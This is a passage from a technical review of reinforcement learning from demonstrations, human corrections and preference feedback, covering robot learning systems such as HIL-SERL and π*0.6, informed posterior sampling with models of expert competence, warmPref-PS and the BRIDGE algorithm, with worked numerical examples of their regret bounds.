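These results show that corrections were necessary for some tasks, but they don't isolate the value of the starting demonstrations. Luo and colleagues did not run a scratch baseline, which would have corrections but no demonstrations. Since a correction is a short demonstration, an operator who took over often in the first few minutes might supply much of the same information as the starting demonstrations.

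Results also depended on how the learner used the demonstrations. One rival method kept the policy's actions close to 200 demonstrations throughout practice and averaged 33% over the three tasks, hardly better than the 31% from cloning. The permanent margin loss had held agents back in much the same way in Enduro. HIL-SERL uses the demonstrations only as examples to learn from, so the policy can depart from them when other actions work better.

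*ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with corrections, but it shapes the value function around the actions people chose. It compares this method with HIL-SERL and other baselines on five real tasks.

### Labelling good and bad actions in π\*0.6

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. The company Physical Intelligence instead starts with one large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

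Demonstrations on that scale vary in quality, and a policy that copies them all equally will also copy the slow and clumsy ones. The researchers therefore labelled the actions. They first trained a value function to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish a task, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage is the progress the robot makes minus the time it takes. Suppose the value function predicts 200 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 120. The robot has cut the remaining work by 80 steps in 50 steps, so the advantage is 30. If the second prediction is 180, the advantage is −30.

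Each training example includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to produce the kind of action that matches the label. When deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the better kind. This method can separate the good and bad moments of a single recording, whereas SDP labelled a whole dataset as bad because of its source.

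The labels seem to make the prior data more useful even before the robot practises. Amin and colleagues found that a model pretrained with the labels and then fine-tuned on demonstrations of the target task did better than one given ordinary supervised training.

The model then attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct mistakes. Every correction gets the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This makes sense only if experts correct well, the assumption RLIF was designed to avoid. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the work, that the quality of corrections varies, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

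After each round of attempts, training starts again from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far. The researchers found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. A bad round also can't permanently erase what the model learned in pretraining.

Practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after pretraining and task demonstrations alone. Final success rates were above 90% in every task except folding varied laundry.

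Performance at assembling cardboard boxes took longer to improve. Each round consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original level after the second. Anyone who had stopped after one round would have concluded that the new data did harm.

Corrections were not always necessary. Two rounds of practice without takeovers raised successes per hour by 50% in folding T-shirts and shorts. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers.

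Two other learning methods used the same robot data in the T-shirt and shorts task and struggled to improve on the starting policy. One of them, which gives poor actions little or no weight instead of labelling them, produced a much slower policy. Bad attempts therefore seem worth keeping if they are labelled as bad.

None of these experiments included a robot without pretraining, so they measure what practice and corrections add to a pretrained model, but not how much pretraining reduces the need for corrections. A robot starting from random weights would probably need a great deal of human help, because the tasks take several minutes and many steps, and HIL-SERL's arms never succeeded at much shorter tasks without such help.

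By April 2026, a more broadly trained model could do some of this work without a separate round of practice. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a single general model matches specialists fine-tuned for individual tasks. It operated an espresso machine about as well as models specialised for the job through reinforcement learning, and it folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data. Better pretraining may therefore reduce the need for task-specific feedback. It hasn't removed the need for task-specific data, since Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets developers fine-tune the latest models on their own recordings.

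### The drop when practice begins

A pretrained robot often gets worse when it starts to learn from new experience, especially if the prior data trained its value function as well as its policy. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim et al., 2025) compared pretrained agents with agents that started from random weights but had the same stored data in their replay buffers. In one example, the agents with random weights did better from the start. In another, the pretrained agents led at first but later fell behind.

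Both groups had the same prior data, so the harm came from training on it in advance, not from negative transfer caused by the data itself.

Shin and colleagues attribute the problem to inaccurate value estimates. As in the Atari experiments, training on stored data can inflate the values of actions missing from the data. Many methods therefore lower the values of unfamiliar actions during pretraining, but this can also leave the values of familiar actions too low.

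This caution can hurt performance once the robot starts to act. Suppose a good grip is actually worth 0.8 and a poor one 0.5, but cautious pretraining estimates them at 0.3 and 0.1. If the robot tries the poor grip and corrects its estimate to 0.5, the poor grip now looks better than the good one, so the robot stops using the good grip it had already learned. It may recover after trying the good grip again, but it performs worse until then.

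The drop in the RIME experiments had a different cause, because their Q-network started from scratch. HIL-SERL avoids the conservative value estimates because it adds demonstrations to the replay buffer without first training a value function on them.

Shin and colleagues' remedy, OPT, adds a stage between pretraining and practice. The policy stays fixed while it collects a batch of new experience, and a second value function trains on the old and new data together. The quantity that training minimises is

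error on old data + error on new data after a trial update on the old data

The second term favours a value function that can learn from the stored data without becoming less accurate on new experience. During practice, the policy follows a weighted average of the two value functions, and both continue to learn. Adding an untrained second value function instead is riskier, because its early estimates often disrupt the policy.

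OPT improved performance by about 30% on average across simulated walking, maze and hand tasks. Its scores on nine locomotion tests totaled 939, compared with 752 for the algorithm it builds on and 861 for the best competing method. Almost half of the gain over the base algorithm came from one test, where the stored data recorded a walker moving at random and the score rose from 0.1 to 88. In another test, OPT did slightly worse than the base algorithm. The simulator supplied the true reward in every test, so the results don't show how well OPT works with mistaken human feedback.

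*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the shift from stored to new data as unresolved. Its agent builds a model of good actions from its own recent experience instead of using stored demonstrations. This avoids the shift but gives up the early advantage that demonstrations provide, so it can work only where an untrained agent sometimes does something worth repeating. HIL-SERL's robot arms never succeeded without human help, so they had no such experience to learn from.

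## Past choices by a rater of unknown competence

π\*0.6 trusts every human correction, while RLIF doesn't assume that people steer well. A learner can also estimate how good a person's choices are and weight them accordingly. This idea is older than the systems described so far. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a Bayesian approach in which a decision-maker treats an expert's opinion as a piece of data. The opinion changes the decision-maker's beliefs a great deal if the expert seems highly competent, and hardly at all if the expert seems incompetent.

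Researchers have worked out the consequences most fully for bandit problems, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

### Bandits and posterior sampling

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms. Each choice brings a noisy reward, and then the learner faces the same choice again. It can't drift into unfamiliar situations as a robot can, so small errors don't compound. The difficulty is deciding how often to try an action that looks worse but may be better. In a language-model version of the problem, each arm is a possible answer and the reward is a user's score.

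Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is a common solution. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the actions' average rewards. In each round, it draws one set of values from this distribution, takes the action that is best under those values, and updates the distribution with the reward it gets. If an action has a 30% chance of being best, the learner picks it 30% of the time. As evidence accumulates, it picks inferior actions less often.

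Stored data can change the learner's prior, the distribution it starts with. If stored data lowers the probability that B is best from 50% to 10%, the learner tries B in only about one in ten early rounds. This saves time if A is better, but if B is better, the learner is slow to collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Two parts of competence

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, studied how much an expert's past choices can improve posterior sampling. Their stored data contains the expert's actions and the rewards that followed. They describe the expert's competence with two numbers, deliberateness (β), which is how reliably the expert acts on their beliefs, and knowledgeability (λ), which is how close those beliefs are to the truth.

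For each action, the expert's believed reward is the true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1/λ. The expert picks action a with probability

exp(β × believed reward of a) / Σ over b of exp(β × believed reward of b)

With two actions and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the expert correctly believes that one action is worth 0.2 more than the other. The expert picks the better action 88% of the time if β is 10, but only 55% of the time if β is 1. Knowledgeability, λ, affects whether the expert believes the right order. If the true gap is 0.2, the chance of believing the wrong order is about 8% when λ is 10 and 44% when λ is 1.

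When a rater has low deliberateness, their slips are independent and add random noise to the data. Low knowledgeability instead causes systematic bias, because the same mistaken belief influences every choice, however large the dataset is.

Informed Thompson sampling starts with many candidate sets of reward values. It weights each candidate by its initial probability, the probability that an expert of the given competence would have made the recorded choices, and the probability of the recorded rewards. A simpler "partially informed" version leaves out the probability of the choices, which amounts to assuming that the expert picked actions at random.

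Hao and colleagues compared both versions with a baseline that learned from scratch, averaging results over 100 runs. The problems had 5 or 20 actions, with 10 stored choices and 1,000 rounds of learning. The partially informed version reduced regret only marginally, and a better expert made almost no difference. The version that included competence reduced regret substantially, and reduced it further as the expert became more deliberate or more knowledgeable.

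The likely reason is that ten noisy recorded rewards add little to the thousand the learner will soon collect itself. The expert's choices can contain much more information because they reflect what the expert already knew about the rewards.

### A short list of promising actions

Hao and colleagues also proved a limit on regret that depends on how far the data narrows the search. They call a set of actions (1 − ε)-informative if it contains the best action with probability at least 1 − ε. One such set consists of every action the expert chose at least once. If the set has U of the K actions on average, expected regret over T rounds is at most

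√(T × U × [ln U + ε ln(K/ε)]) + C × T × ε

Here C is an upper limit on the expected difference between the highest and lowest average rewards. The table shows the formula's values for 100 actions and 1,000 rounds, with C set to 6.07, the paper's value for rewards that follow a standard normal distribution.

| Stored data | Actions in the set | Chance of missing the best action | Limit on regret |
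|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 679 |
| Good short list | 5 | 0.1% | 96 |
| Less reliable short list | 5 | 5% | 403 |

A 5% chance that the short list omits the best action removes about half the list's benefit. But the list exists only in the proof, so the learner keeps every action available and can still discover that the expert overlooked a good one. BRIDGE, by contrast, uses demonstrations to limit which behaviours people compare.

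The two parts of competence interact in the full version of the limit, which includes a penalty for imperfect knowledge, exp(β√(2 ln(TK))/λ), that grows with β. With 5 actions, 1,000 rounds and a λ of 10, the penalty rises from about 8 when β is 5 to about 900 million when β is 50. More deliberateness therefore helps only if the expert's beliefs are accurate enough. A very deliberate expert with a mistaken belief keeps choosing the same wrong action, and the dataset may never include the best one.

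In practice, the learner doesn't know the expert's competence, β, but can estimate it from how scattered the choices are, since a careless expert spreads them over more actions. In the experiments, using an estimate increased regret, but the learner still did much better than the scratch baseline. Informed sampling also kept its advantage when the learner assumed values of β between 1 and 20 for an expert whose true β was 10, and when the expert followed a different rule for choosing.

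Estimating λ is much harder, because a dataset from one expert contains only one belief to compare with the truth. Hao and colleagues argue that an exact value is often unnecessary, since their method tolerated wrong values of λ. But a method that measures only how scattered the choices are would give a high β both to an expert who is always right and to one who always makes the same wrong choice.

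### Stored comparisons followed by scores

Much of the stored human feedback on language models consists of comparisons without scores. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to such data. Its algorithm, warmPref-PS, starts with a rater's comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of actions and then learns from numerical scores.

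One suggested use is personalisation, where a developer already has comparisons from the general population and wants to adapt a model to one user, who gives scores. Here λ measures how closely the user's tastes match everyone else's, so a low λ doesn't mean that the raters were mistaken.

The algorithm estimates both the true rewards, θ, and the rewards the rater believes in, ϑ, by minimising the sum of four terms.

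| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | ½ Σ (score − score predicted by θ)² | fits θ to the new feedback |
| Comparisons | −Σ ln P(rater's choice, given ϑ and β) | fits ϑ to the stored choices |
| Link | (λ²/2) × ‖θ − ϑ‖² | keeps the two sets of rewards close |
| Starting estimate | ½ (θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀) | keeps θ near its initial estimate μ₀, allowing for its uncertainty Σ₀ |

The link term determines how much the old comparisons matter. If λ is near zero, ϑ can take whatever values fit the comparisons without affecting θ. If λ is very large, ϑ and θ must be almost equal, so the learner treats the rater's beliefs as true.

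Minimising the sum gives a single best estimate, but posterior sampling needs a random draw. In each round, the algorithm adds noise to the scores and the starting estimate, drops about half the stored comparisons at random, and repeats the minimisation. It can use separate beliefs and competence values for each rater when the data come from several.

Agnihotri and colleagues' standard experiment had 10 arms, 20 stored comparisons and 100 rounds, with results averaged over 5 runs. The baselines were two versions of posterior sampling that did not use the comparisons. With only 5 comparisons from a rater the researchers describe as mediocre (a β of 5), their method reduced regret by 25% to 50%. More comparisons or a more competent rater reduced it further. Other tests varied the similarity between actions and the number of features that determined the actions' rewards. In those tests, regret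 was between 33 and 35 with the stored comparisons, and between 58 and 64 for ordinary posterior sampling without them.

Five comparisons help partly because the 10 arms have only four underlying features. Learning that one arm is better than another also gives the algorithm information about the other eight. Real answers to a prompt differ in many more ways, so a few comparisons might help less.

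warmPref-PS also outperformed the baselines when the learner had the wrong values for β or λ, and when the rater followed a different rule. But these tests say little about the danger of trusting someone with mistaken beliefs. In the standard experiment λ was 100, so the rater's belief about each feature was typically off by only 0.01. In the test with the wrong λ, the true value was 1,000. The learner could have trusted this rater too little, but there was hardly any way to trust them too much.

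Agnihotri and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset, so all the data was synthetic, including the rater's comparisons and the later scores. The experiments therefore can't show whether real raters' mistakes follow the formula. In a preliminary extension, the learner could also pay for a new comparison from the same rater when its two best actions seemed close.

### How many comparisons are enough

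For two actions, Agnihotri and colleagues derive how many stored comparisons are enough to identify the better one. Their formula assumes that the rater's belief is exactly right. If either action is equally likely to be better at the start, the number must exceed

ln(1/ε − 1) / (β × reward gap)

where ε is the acceptable chance of error. For a 5% error rate, the numerator is ln 19, or 2.94. With a reward gap of 0.2, the formula gives about 1.5 comparisons for a β of 10, 15 for a β of 1, and 147 for a β of 0.1.

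These numbers are too low for unreliable raters, because the proof assumes that the rater chooses the better action in every comparison. When β is 1, the rater does so only 55% of the time, so the chance of choosing the better action in all 15 comparisons is about one in 8,000.

A more realistic estimate accounts for answers that cancel out. It is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence adds on this scale. An answer in favour of the better action adds β × gap to its log-odds, and an answer against it subtracts the same amount. The table compares the formula with the number of comparisons at which the expected log-odds reach ln 19.

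| Deliberateness | Answers favouring the better action | Comparisons, by the formula | Comparisons, allowing for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 55% | 15 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 147 | 14,700 |

When β is already low, reducing it by a factor of ten makes each answer a tenth as informative and makes the answers contradict each other more, so the rater has to provide about a hundred times as many answers.

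The paper's guarantee for larger problems requires much more data. With 10 actions that appear equally often and a rater who never makes a mistake, its formula requires about 4,600 comparisons for a 5% error rate, whereas 5 comparisons were enough to reduce regret in the experiments. Stored data can reduce the feedback needed later long before it identifies the best action, because ruling out a few poor actions helps.

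### The cost of misplaced trust

An invented example, not from either paper, shows how much damage a trusted but mistaken rater can do. Action A is worth 0.2 more than action B, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner knows the size of the gap but not which action is better. A rater with a β of 10 believes B is worth 0.2 more and has answered 20 comparisons. The learner assumes the rater's beliefs are exactly right.

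The rater favours B in 88% of the answers. Each answer moves the log-odds by 2 towards the option the rater chose, so the average shift per comparison is 2 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 1.5, towards B. After all 20 comparisons, the expected log-odds against the truth are about 30, or odds of more than ten trillion to one.

The feedback stage has to undo this. Each pair of scores, one for A and one for B, moves the log-odds back by an average of 0.04, the square of the reward gap. The learner needs about 760 pairs to return to even odds. A learner that started with no data would need only about 75 pairs to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A.

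The figure of 760 is probably too optimistic because it assumes the learner tries both actions equally often. At odds of ten trillion to one, posterior sampling would almost never choose A, so the learner would have almost no scores for A to compare with B's.

The stored data would have saved about 75 pairs of scores if the rater had been right, but a mistaken rater adds about 760. Trusting the rater completely is therefore worthwhile, on average, only if the chance that they have the order right is above about 91%. Extra comparisons from the same rater worsen this trade-off. Two comparisons provide most of the benefit, because they are enough on average to reach odds of about 20 to 1, and they add only about 76 pairs if the rater is wrong. The other 18 bring little further benefit but could require almost 700 more pairs.

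Too much trust in a mediocre demonstrator had similarly held back the Atari agents in Enduro.

Using a finite λ allows for some error in the rater's beliefs, which prevents most of the harm from a mistaken rater while keeping much of the benefit of a correct one. Knowing exactly what the rater believes is then like having one measurement of each action's reward with a typical error of 1/λ, which is as precise as the average of λ² scores that each have a typical error of 1. If the learner assumes a λ of 10, the rater's belief counts for at most 100 scores per action, however many comparisons there are. In the example, the log-odds against the truth can't exceed about 4, and around 100 pairs of scores would undo them. A correct rater could still raise the odds in favour of the better action to about 55 to 1.

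The same imbalance appears in a more general result by Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*. They studied two actions and two possible sets of rewards, where the prior gives the true set probability p. In the worst case, regret over T rounds grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Leaving out constants, regret is 0.1√T if the prior gives the truth a 99% probability and 10√T if it gives it 1%. With even odds, regret is roughly √T, so a good prior can reduce it by at most about √T, while the 1% prior adds about 9√T.

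Other guarantees for posterior sampling also weaken when the prior is wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives an upper bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of rounds. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the upper bound on average regret per round has two parts, and the part due to a wrong prior doesn't shrink as learning continues, while the other does. The actual loss may be much smaller than either bound.

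Checking stored data against its own experience is not enough for a learner to avoid the risk. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) considers stored rewards that may differ from the rewards the learner now gets, and shows that without some known limit on that difference, no method can outperform UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores the stored data. If the learner does know a useful limit, the paper's MIN-UCB method does better than UCB by using the stored data when it seems informative and ignoring it otherwise. Choosing a value of λ is a similar assumption, made in advance, about how far a rater's beliefs are likely to be from the truth.

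Biased data can help. In one test case in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025), the stored data overstates the best arm's reward and understates the others', which makes the best arm easier to find.

### Learning when to trust an expert

A learner sometimes sees how well an expert did without seeing what the expert chose. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, studied this case. They proved that expected regret is at most

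C × √(T × [H − I])

where H measures the initial uncertainty about which action is best, I is the average amount by which the expert's results reduce it, and C depends on the problem. If 50 actions are equally likely to be best, H is ln 50, or 3.9. If the results leave only 5 equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty is ln 5, or 1.6, and the limit falls by 36%.

Hao and colleagues developed a limit that depends on both the number of promising actions and the uncertainty about them, because limits based on uncertainty alone show only a small part of how much good data can help. If the data narrowed 50 actions to 5 that were certain to include the best one, their limit would fall by about 80%.

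An expert's results can also be useless, even when the expert always acts perfectly. Suppose one of 50 slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the others pay out less often. Learning that an expert wins 80% of the time doesn't reveal which machine the expert plays. The results help only if the best action would produce different results in different possible worlds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions. When the best action had the same reward distribution in every world, the expert's results didn't reduce regret. When the distributions varied slightly between worlds, 2,000 results reduced it almost to zero from the start. In a third version, the best action in the true world always gave the same reward, and five results were enough to eliminate regret in every run.

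They also gave learners data from flawed experts that the learners assumed were perfect. One kind of expert sometimes chose other actions at random. This data slowed learning compared with perfect data, but at worst the learner did no better than with no data. Another kind sometimes supplied results chosen to point to the wrong world. When most of the results were misleading, regret was higher than with no data, which is negative transfer.

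A learner can guard against a flawed expert by estimating, as it learns about the rewards, how often the expert chooses each action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this in a setting where the learner could use only one result in each round, its own latest or the expert's. It used whichever it expected to reveal more about the best action. The expert chose the best action half the time and a random action otherwise.

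When the best action always gave the same reward, a learner that assumed a perfect expert had high regret throughout. A learner that estimated the expert's habits found the expert unreliable and relied on its own results instead. The expert's random mistakes were probably so damaging to the first learner because it treated every expert result as coming from the best action. If a result differed from that action's fixed reward, the learner gave the true world a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

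This safeguard assumes that the expert follows a fixed policy and can't invent results. Someone who can report false rewards could still mislead the learner.

### Tasks with many steps

In most tasks, an action affects what the learner can do next. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to such tasks. The expert is more likely to choose actions with high Q-values, and β again measures how reliably the expert does so. In the exact version, the learner draws a possible model of the whole task, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws another. The experiments used an approximation that minimises a randomly perturbed loss, as warmPref-PS does.

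One test was RiverSwim, a chain of situations with a small reward at the near end and a larger one at the far end. A learner that explores too little settles for the small reward. The table shows total regret over 100,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs. The last column gives the regret for the better of two other algorithms that learned without demonstrations.

| Task | No demonstrations | Demonstrations as ordinary experience | Demonstrations with competence modelled | Best other algorithm without demonstrations |
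|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 25 situations | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 | 4,600 |
| RiverSwim, 100 situations | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 | 32,600 |
| Ring of 10 random problems | 5,000 | 3,000 | 213 | 3,500 |
| Four-room grid | 6,300 | 3,200 | 161 | 72 |
| Two-room grid | 4,700 | 3,400 | 760 | 145 |

In the 25-state version of RiverSwim, the stored data covered only 250 steps. Treating these steps as ordinary experience reduced regret by 13%, while modelling the expert's competence reduced it by more than 99%. An expert who keeps heading for the far end provides evidence that it is worth reaching, and the simpler method does not use that evidence.

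In the two grid tasks, an algorithm with no demonstrations did better than the informed learner. Part of the demonstrations' benefit there came from compensating for the learner's poor exploration, and the same may have happened in Q\*bert.

The theory behind the method assumes that the expert knows the Q-values exactly and that the learner knows β. Under these and some further conditions, the chance that the learner's first policy is wrong falls exponentially as the dataset grows. The part of regret that increases over time is proportional to the square root of that chance, so regret falls too.

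Tang and colleagues also tested experts who didn't fit these assumptions, while the learner still estimated a single value of β. In the 50-situation version of RiverSwim, this learner's regret was 137 with an expert who fitted the assumptions. It rose to 2,338 when the expert's Q-values contained errors, compared with 38,745 for the learner that ignored competence. When the expert's deliberateness also varied from one situation to another, regret rose to 8,993.

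Combining data from different kinds of experts sometimes removed almost all the benefit of accounting for competence. In the same task, regret was 5,051 with a balanced mixture but 38,532 with another mixture that pooled the experts' data, compared with 38,538 for the learner that ignored competence. The pooled approach worked well in two other tasks. A single competence value can therefore fail badly for a mixed dataset, which is what most developers have.

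In the feedback stage of these studies, the learner received rewards or scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to multi-step tasks in which the learner receives only comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Its algorithm, PSPL, models the competence of the rater who made the stored comparisons and samples possible rewards together with possible effects of each action. The algorithm's guarantee covers simple regret, the gap between the final policy and the best one. This measure suits systems that finish learning before anyone relies on them.

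## Expert demonstrations used to limit which behaviours people compare

A posterior sampler that relies too heavily on an expert rarely tries other actions, but it still can. Demonstrations can also be used to rule policies out entirely. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proposes an algorithm called BRIDGE that discards every policy too different from the expert's, so people compare only those that remain. The paper is motivated by robotics and health care, where trying an unfamiliar policy can be dangerous. Discarding policies also reduces the number of comparisons needed, provided the best policy is not among those discarded.

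### From demonstrations to a ball of policies

BRIDGE starts with recordings of an expert attempting a task, without rewards. It uses them to clone the expert's policy and estimate the environment's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. In a small task, it can estimate these probabilities by counting outcomes. If a robot pressed "up" 50 times in one square and moved up 40 times, the estimated probability of moving up is 80%.

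BRIDGE then draws a ball around the clone, which is the set of all policies within a certain distance of it. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which depends on how much two policies' behaviour overlaps. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities that the two policies produce a particular attempt τ, the squared distance is

D² = 1 − Σ over τ of √(P(τ) × Q(τ))

Identical policies are at distance 0, and policies that never produce the same attempt are at distance 1. If each policy has one fixed action for each situation, D² is the probability that an attempt reaches a situation where the two would act differently. For example, if two delivery robots differ only in what they do at a blocked door, and 4% of trips reach one, then D² is 0.04 and the distance is 0.2.

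More demonstrations allow a smaller ball because they rule out more policies. If a policy would depart from the expert in 3% of attempts, the chance that none of 100 demonstrations reveals the difference is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 400 demonstrations, the same 5% chance applies to a policy that departs in only 0.75% of attempts. The departure rate that could go undetected at a fixed chance therefore falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The distance is the square root of that rate, so the radius falls as 1/√n and halves with four times as many demonstrations.

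The radius in the paper's theorem also allows for errors in the estimated dynamics:

radius = α/√n + (β/√n) × [1 + √(H × (1 + 2α/(γ√n)))]

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and α and β grow with the number of situations and actions. The quantity γ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation, action and step that occurs in the expert's behaviour.

This radius is far too large to be useful. One of the paper's test tasks is a grid of 16 squares with five actions and ten steps. For 95% confidence and 1,000 demonstrations, the formula gives a radius of at least 34, although no two policies can be more than 1 apart. The ball would exclude no policies until the expert had recorded more than a million demonstrations. In the paper's experiments, far fewer demonstrations are enough to exclude most policies, so the experiments must have used a much smaller radius than the one the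 theorem covers.

### Comparisons inside the ball

BRIDGE summarises each attempt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, such as counts of how often the robot visited each square. It assumes that people judge an attempt by a weighted sum of these numbers, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It learns the weights.

In each round, BRIDGE picks the two policies in the ball whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights and the dynamics. A person compares one attempt by each policy. BRIDGE then updates its estimates and drops any policy that another policy in the ball beats by more than the remaining uncertainty.

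Leaving out constants and minor factors, Macuglia and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds is, with high probability, at most

√T × √ln(1 + T/n) + √T/√(nγ)

The table shows both terms for 1,000 rounds, with two values of γ.

| Demonstrations | Logarithmic term | γ term, rarest behaviour at 1% | γ term, rarest behaviour at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 | 100 |
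| 100,000 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The γ term accounts for rare situations. If the expert does something in only one attempt in 10,000, a few hundred demonstrations will probably not include it, and BRIDGE will have little information about what happens in that situation. This term can easily be the larger of the two. The detailed version of the theorem in the paper's appendix has another term, proportional to √T/n^(1/4), which the short version omits. This additional term falls only tenfold between the top and bottom rows, so it would dominate with very large datasets.

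When demonstrations far outnumber rounds, the logarithmic term is almost exactly T/√n. A learner could get roughly that guarantee without any comparisons, because if the best policy is in a ball with a radius of about 1/√n, any other policy in the ball loses at most about 1/√n per round, again leaving out constants. The 3 in the bottom row therefore comes almost entirely from good imitation rather than human feedback. In the top row, T/√n would be 316, and comparisons reduce this to 68.

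### Results in four environments

Macuglia and colleagues compared BRIDGE with cloning alone and with an existing algorithm that learns from comparisons alone.

| Task | Steps per attempt | Demonstrations | Candidate policies before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP, five linked situations | 8 | 2 | all 1,024 possible policies |
| Gridworld, a 4 × 4 grid | 10 | 10 | 500,000 random policies |
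| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 50 | 20 | the clone and noisy copies of it |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 100 | 30 | the clone and noisy copies of it |

BRIDGE had lower average cumulative regret than both alternatives in every task, over at least 20 runs. It also narrowed its list of candidates faster than the algorithm without the ball. A simulated teacher made all the comparisons using the true reward.

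The algorithm that learned from comparisons alone benefited indirectly from the demonstrations, so it was not a true from-scratch baseline. In Gridworld it chose from a list of 1,000 policies that included everything in BRIDGE's ball, and in Reacher and Ant it chose from the same noisy copies of the clone. A learner that had to search all possible policies would probably have done worse. During the feedback stage, both algorithms picked the best policy from a fixed list rather than training a new one, which is an easier problem than most developers face.

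The experiments also measured regret for the policy that each algorithm currently ranked best, whereas the theorem defines it for the two policies that people are asked to compare. The curves therefore leave out the regret from trying poor policies, which matters most in the dangerous settings that motivated the method.

### Radius, quantity, quality and embedding

The ball's radius had a large effect in Reacher. With a wide ball, BRIDGE did little better than the algorithm without a ball. Shrinking the ball reduced regret until the ball excluded the good policies, and then regret rose. The best radius depends on how far the clone is from the best policy, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

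In Gridworld, Macuglia and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that stayed in the ball, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
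| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean data, 100 times as many demonstrations cut BRIDGE's list of candidate policies to about a twelfth of its size. When 10% of the actions were random, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 made almost no difference to the list's size, even though more data usually averages out random noise.

A short list of policies is useful only if it contains a good one, and these percentages don't show whether it did. They are also hard to reconcile with the main Gridworld experiment, where BRIDGE had 10 demonstrations and kept fewer than 50 of the 500,000 policies. In the table, 10 demonstrations eliminate almost none. The two experiments must have used very different radii or candidate lists, so the choice of radius seems to have affected the filtering more than the number of demonstrations did.

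More demonstrations lowered regret in Reacher by adding better policies to BRIDGE's list of candidate policies. BRIDGE quickly found the best policy on its list in every case, so the prior data, rather than the number of comparisons, limited the final result.

The choice of embedding mattered at least as much. Macuglia and colleagues tried one that closely matched Reacher's true reward, one that averaged the situations and actions over the attempt, and one that recorded only the final situation. Both BRIDGE and the algorithm without a ball learned much faster with the embedding that matched the reward. The two general-purpose embeddings could not represent the reward's penalty for harsh movements, so the learner could not distinguish policies that differed only in harshness, however many comparisons it received.

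### When the demonstrator is not the best

The theorem uses the same symbol for the demonstrator's policy and the best possible policy, so it assumes that the expert is optimal. The proof depends on this assumption. As demonstrations accumulate, the ball shrinks around whatever policy produced them.

Suppose a robot arm stacks cups, and in 4% of attempts a cup arrives on its side. The demonstrator always throws these cups away. The best policy stands them up, which earns an extra point, and otherwise acts like the demonstrator. The distance between these policies is 0.2, the same as for the two delivery robots.

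Suppose the radius is 2/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and the clone copies the demonstrator exactly. With 25 demonstrations, the radius is 0.4, so the ball contains the best policy and people can discover that they prefer it. With 400 demonstrations, the radius is 0.1, and the ball excludes every policy that stands the cup up. In every pair that people compare, the arm throws the cup away in both attempts. The arm loses 0.04 points per attempt, or 40 points over 1,000 attempts and 4,000 over 100,000, whatever feedback people give.

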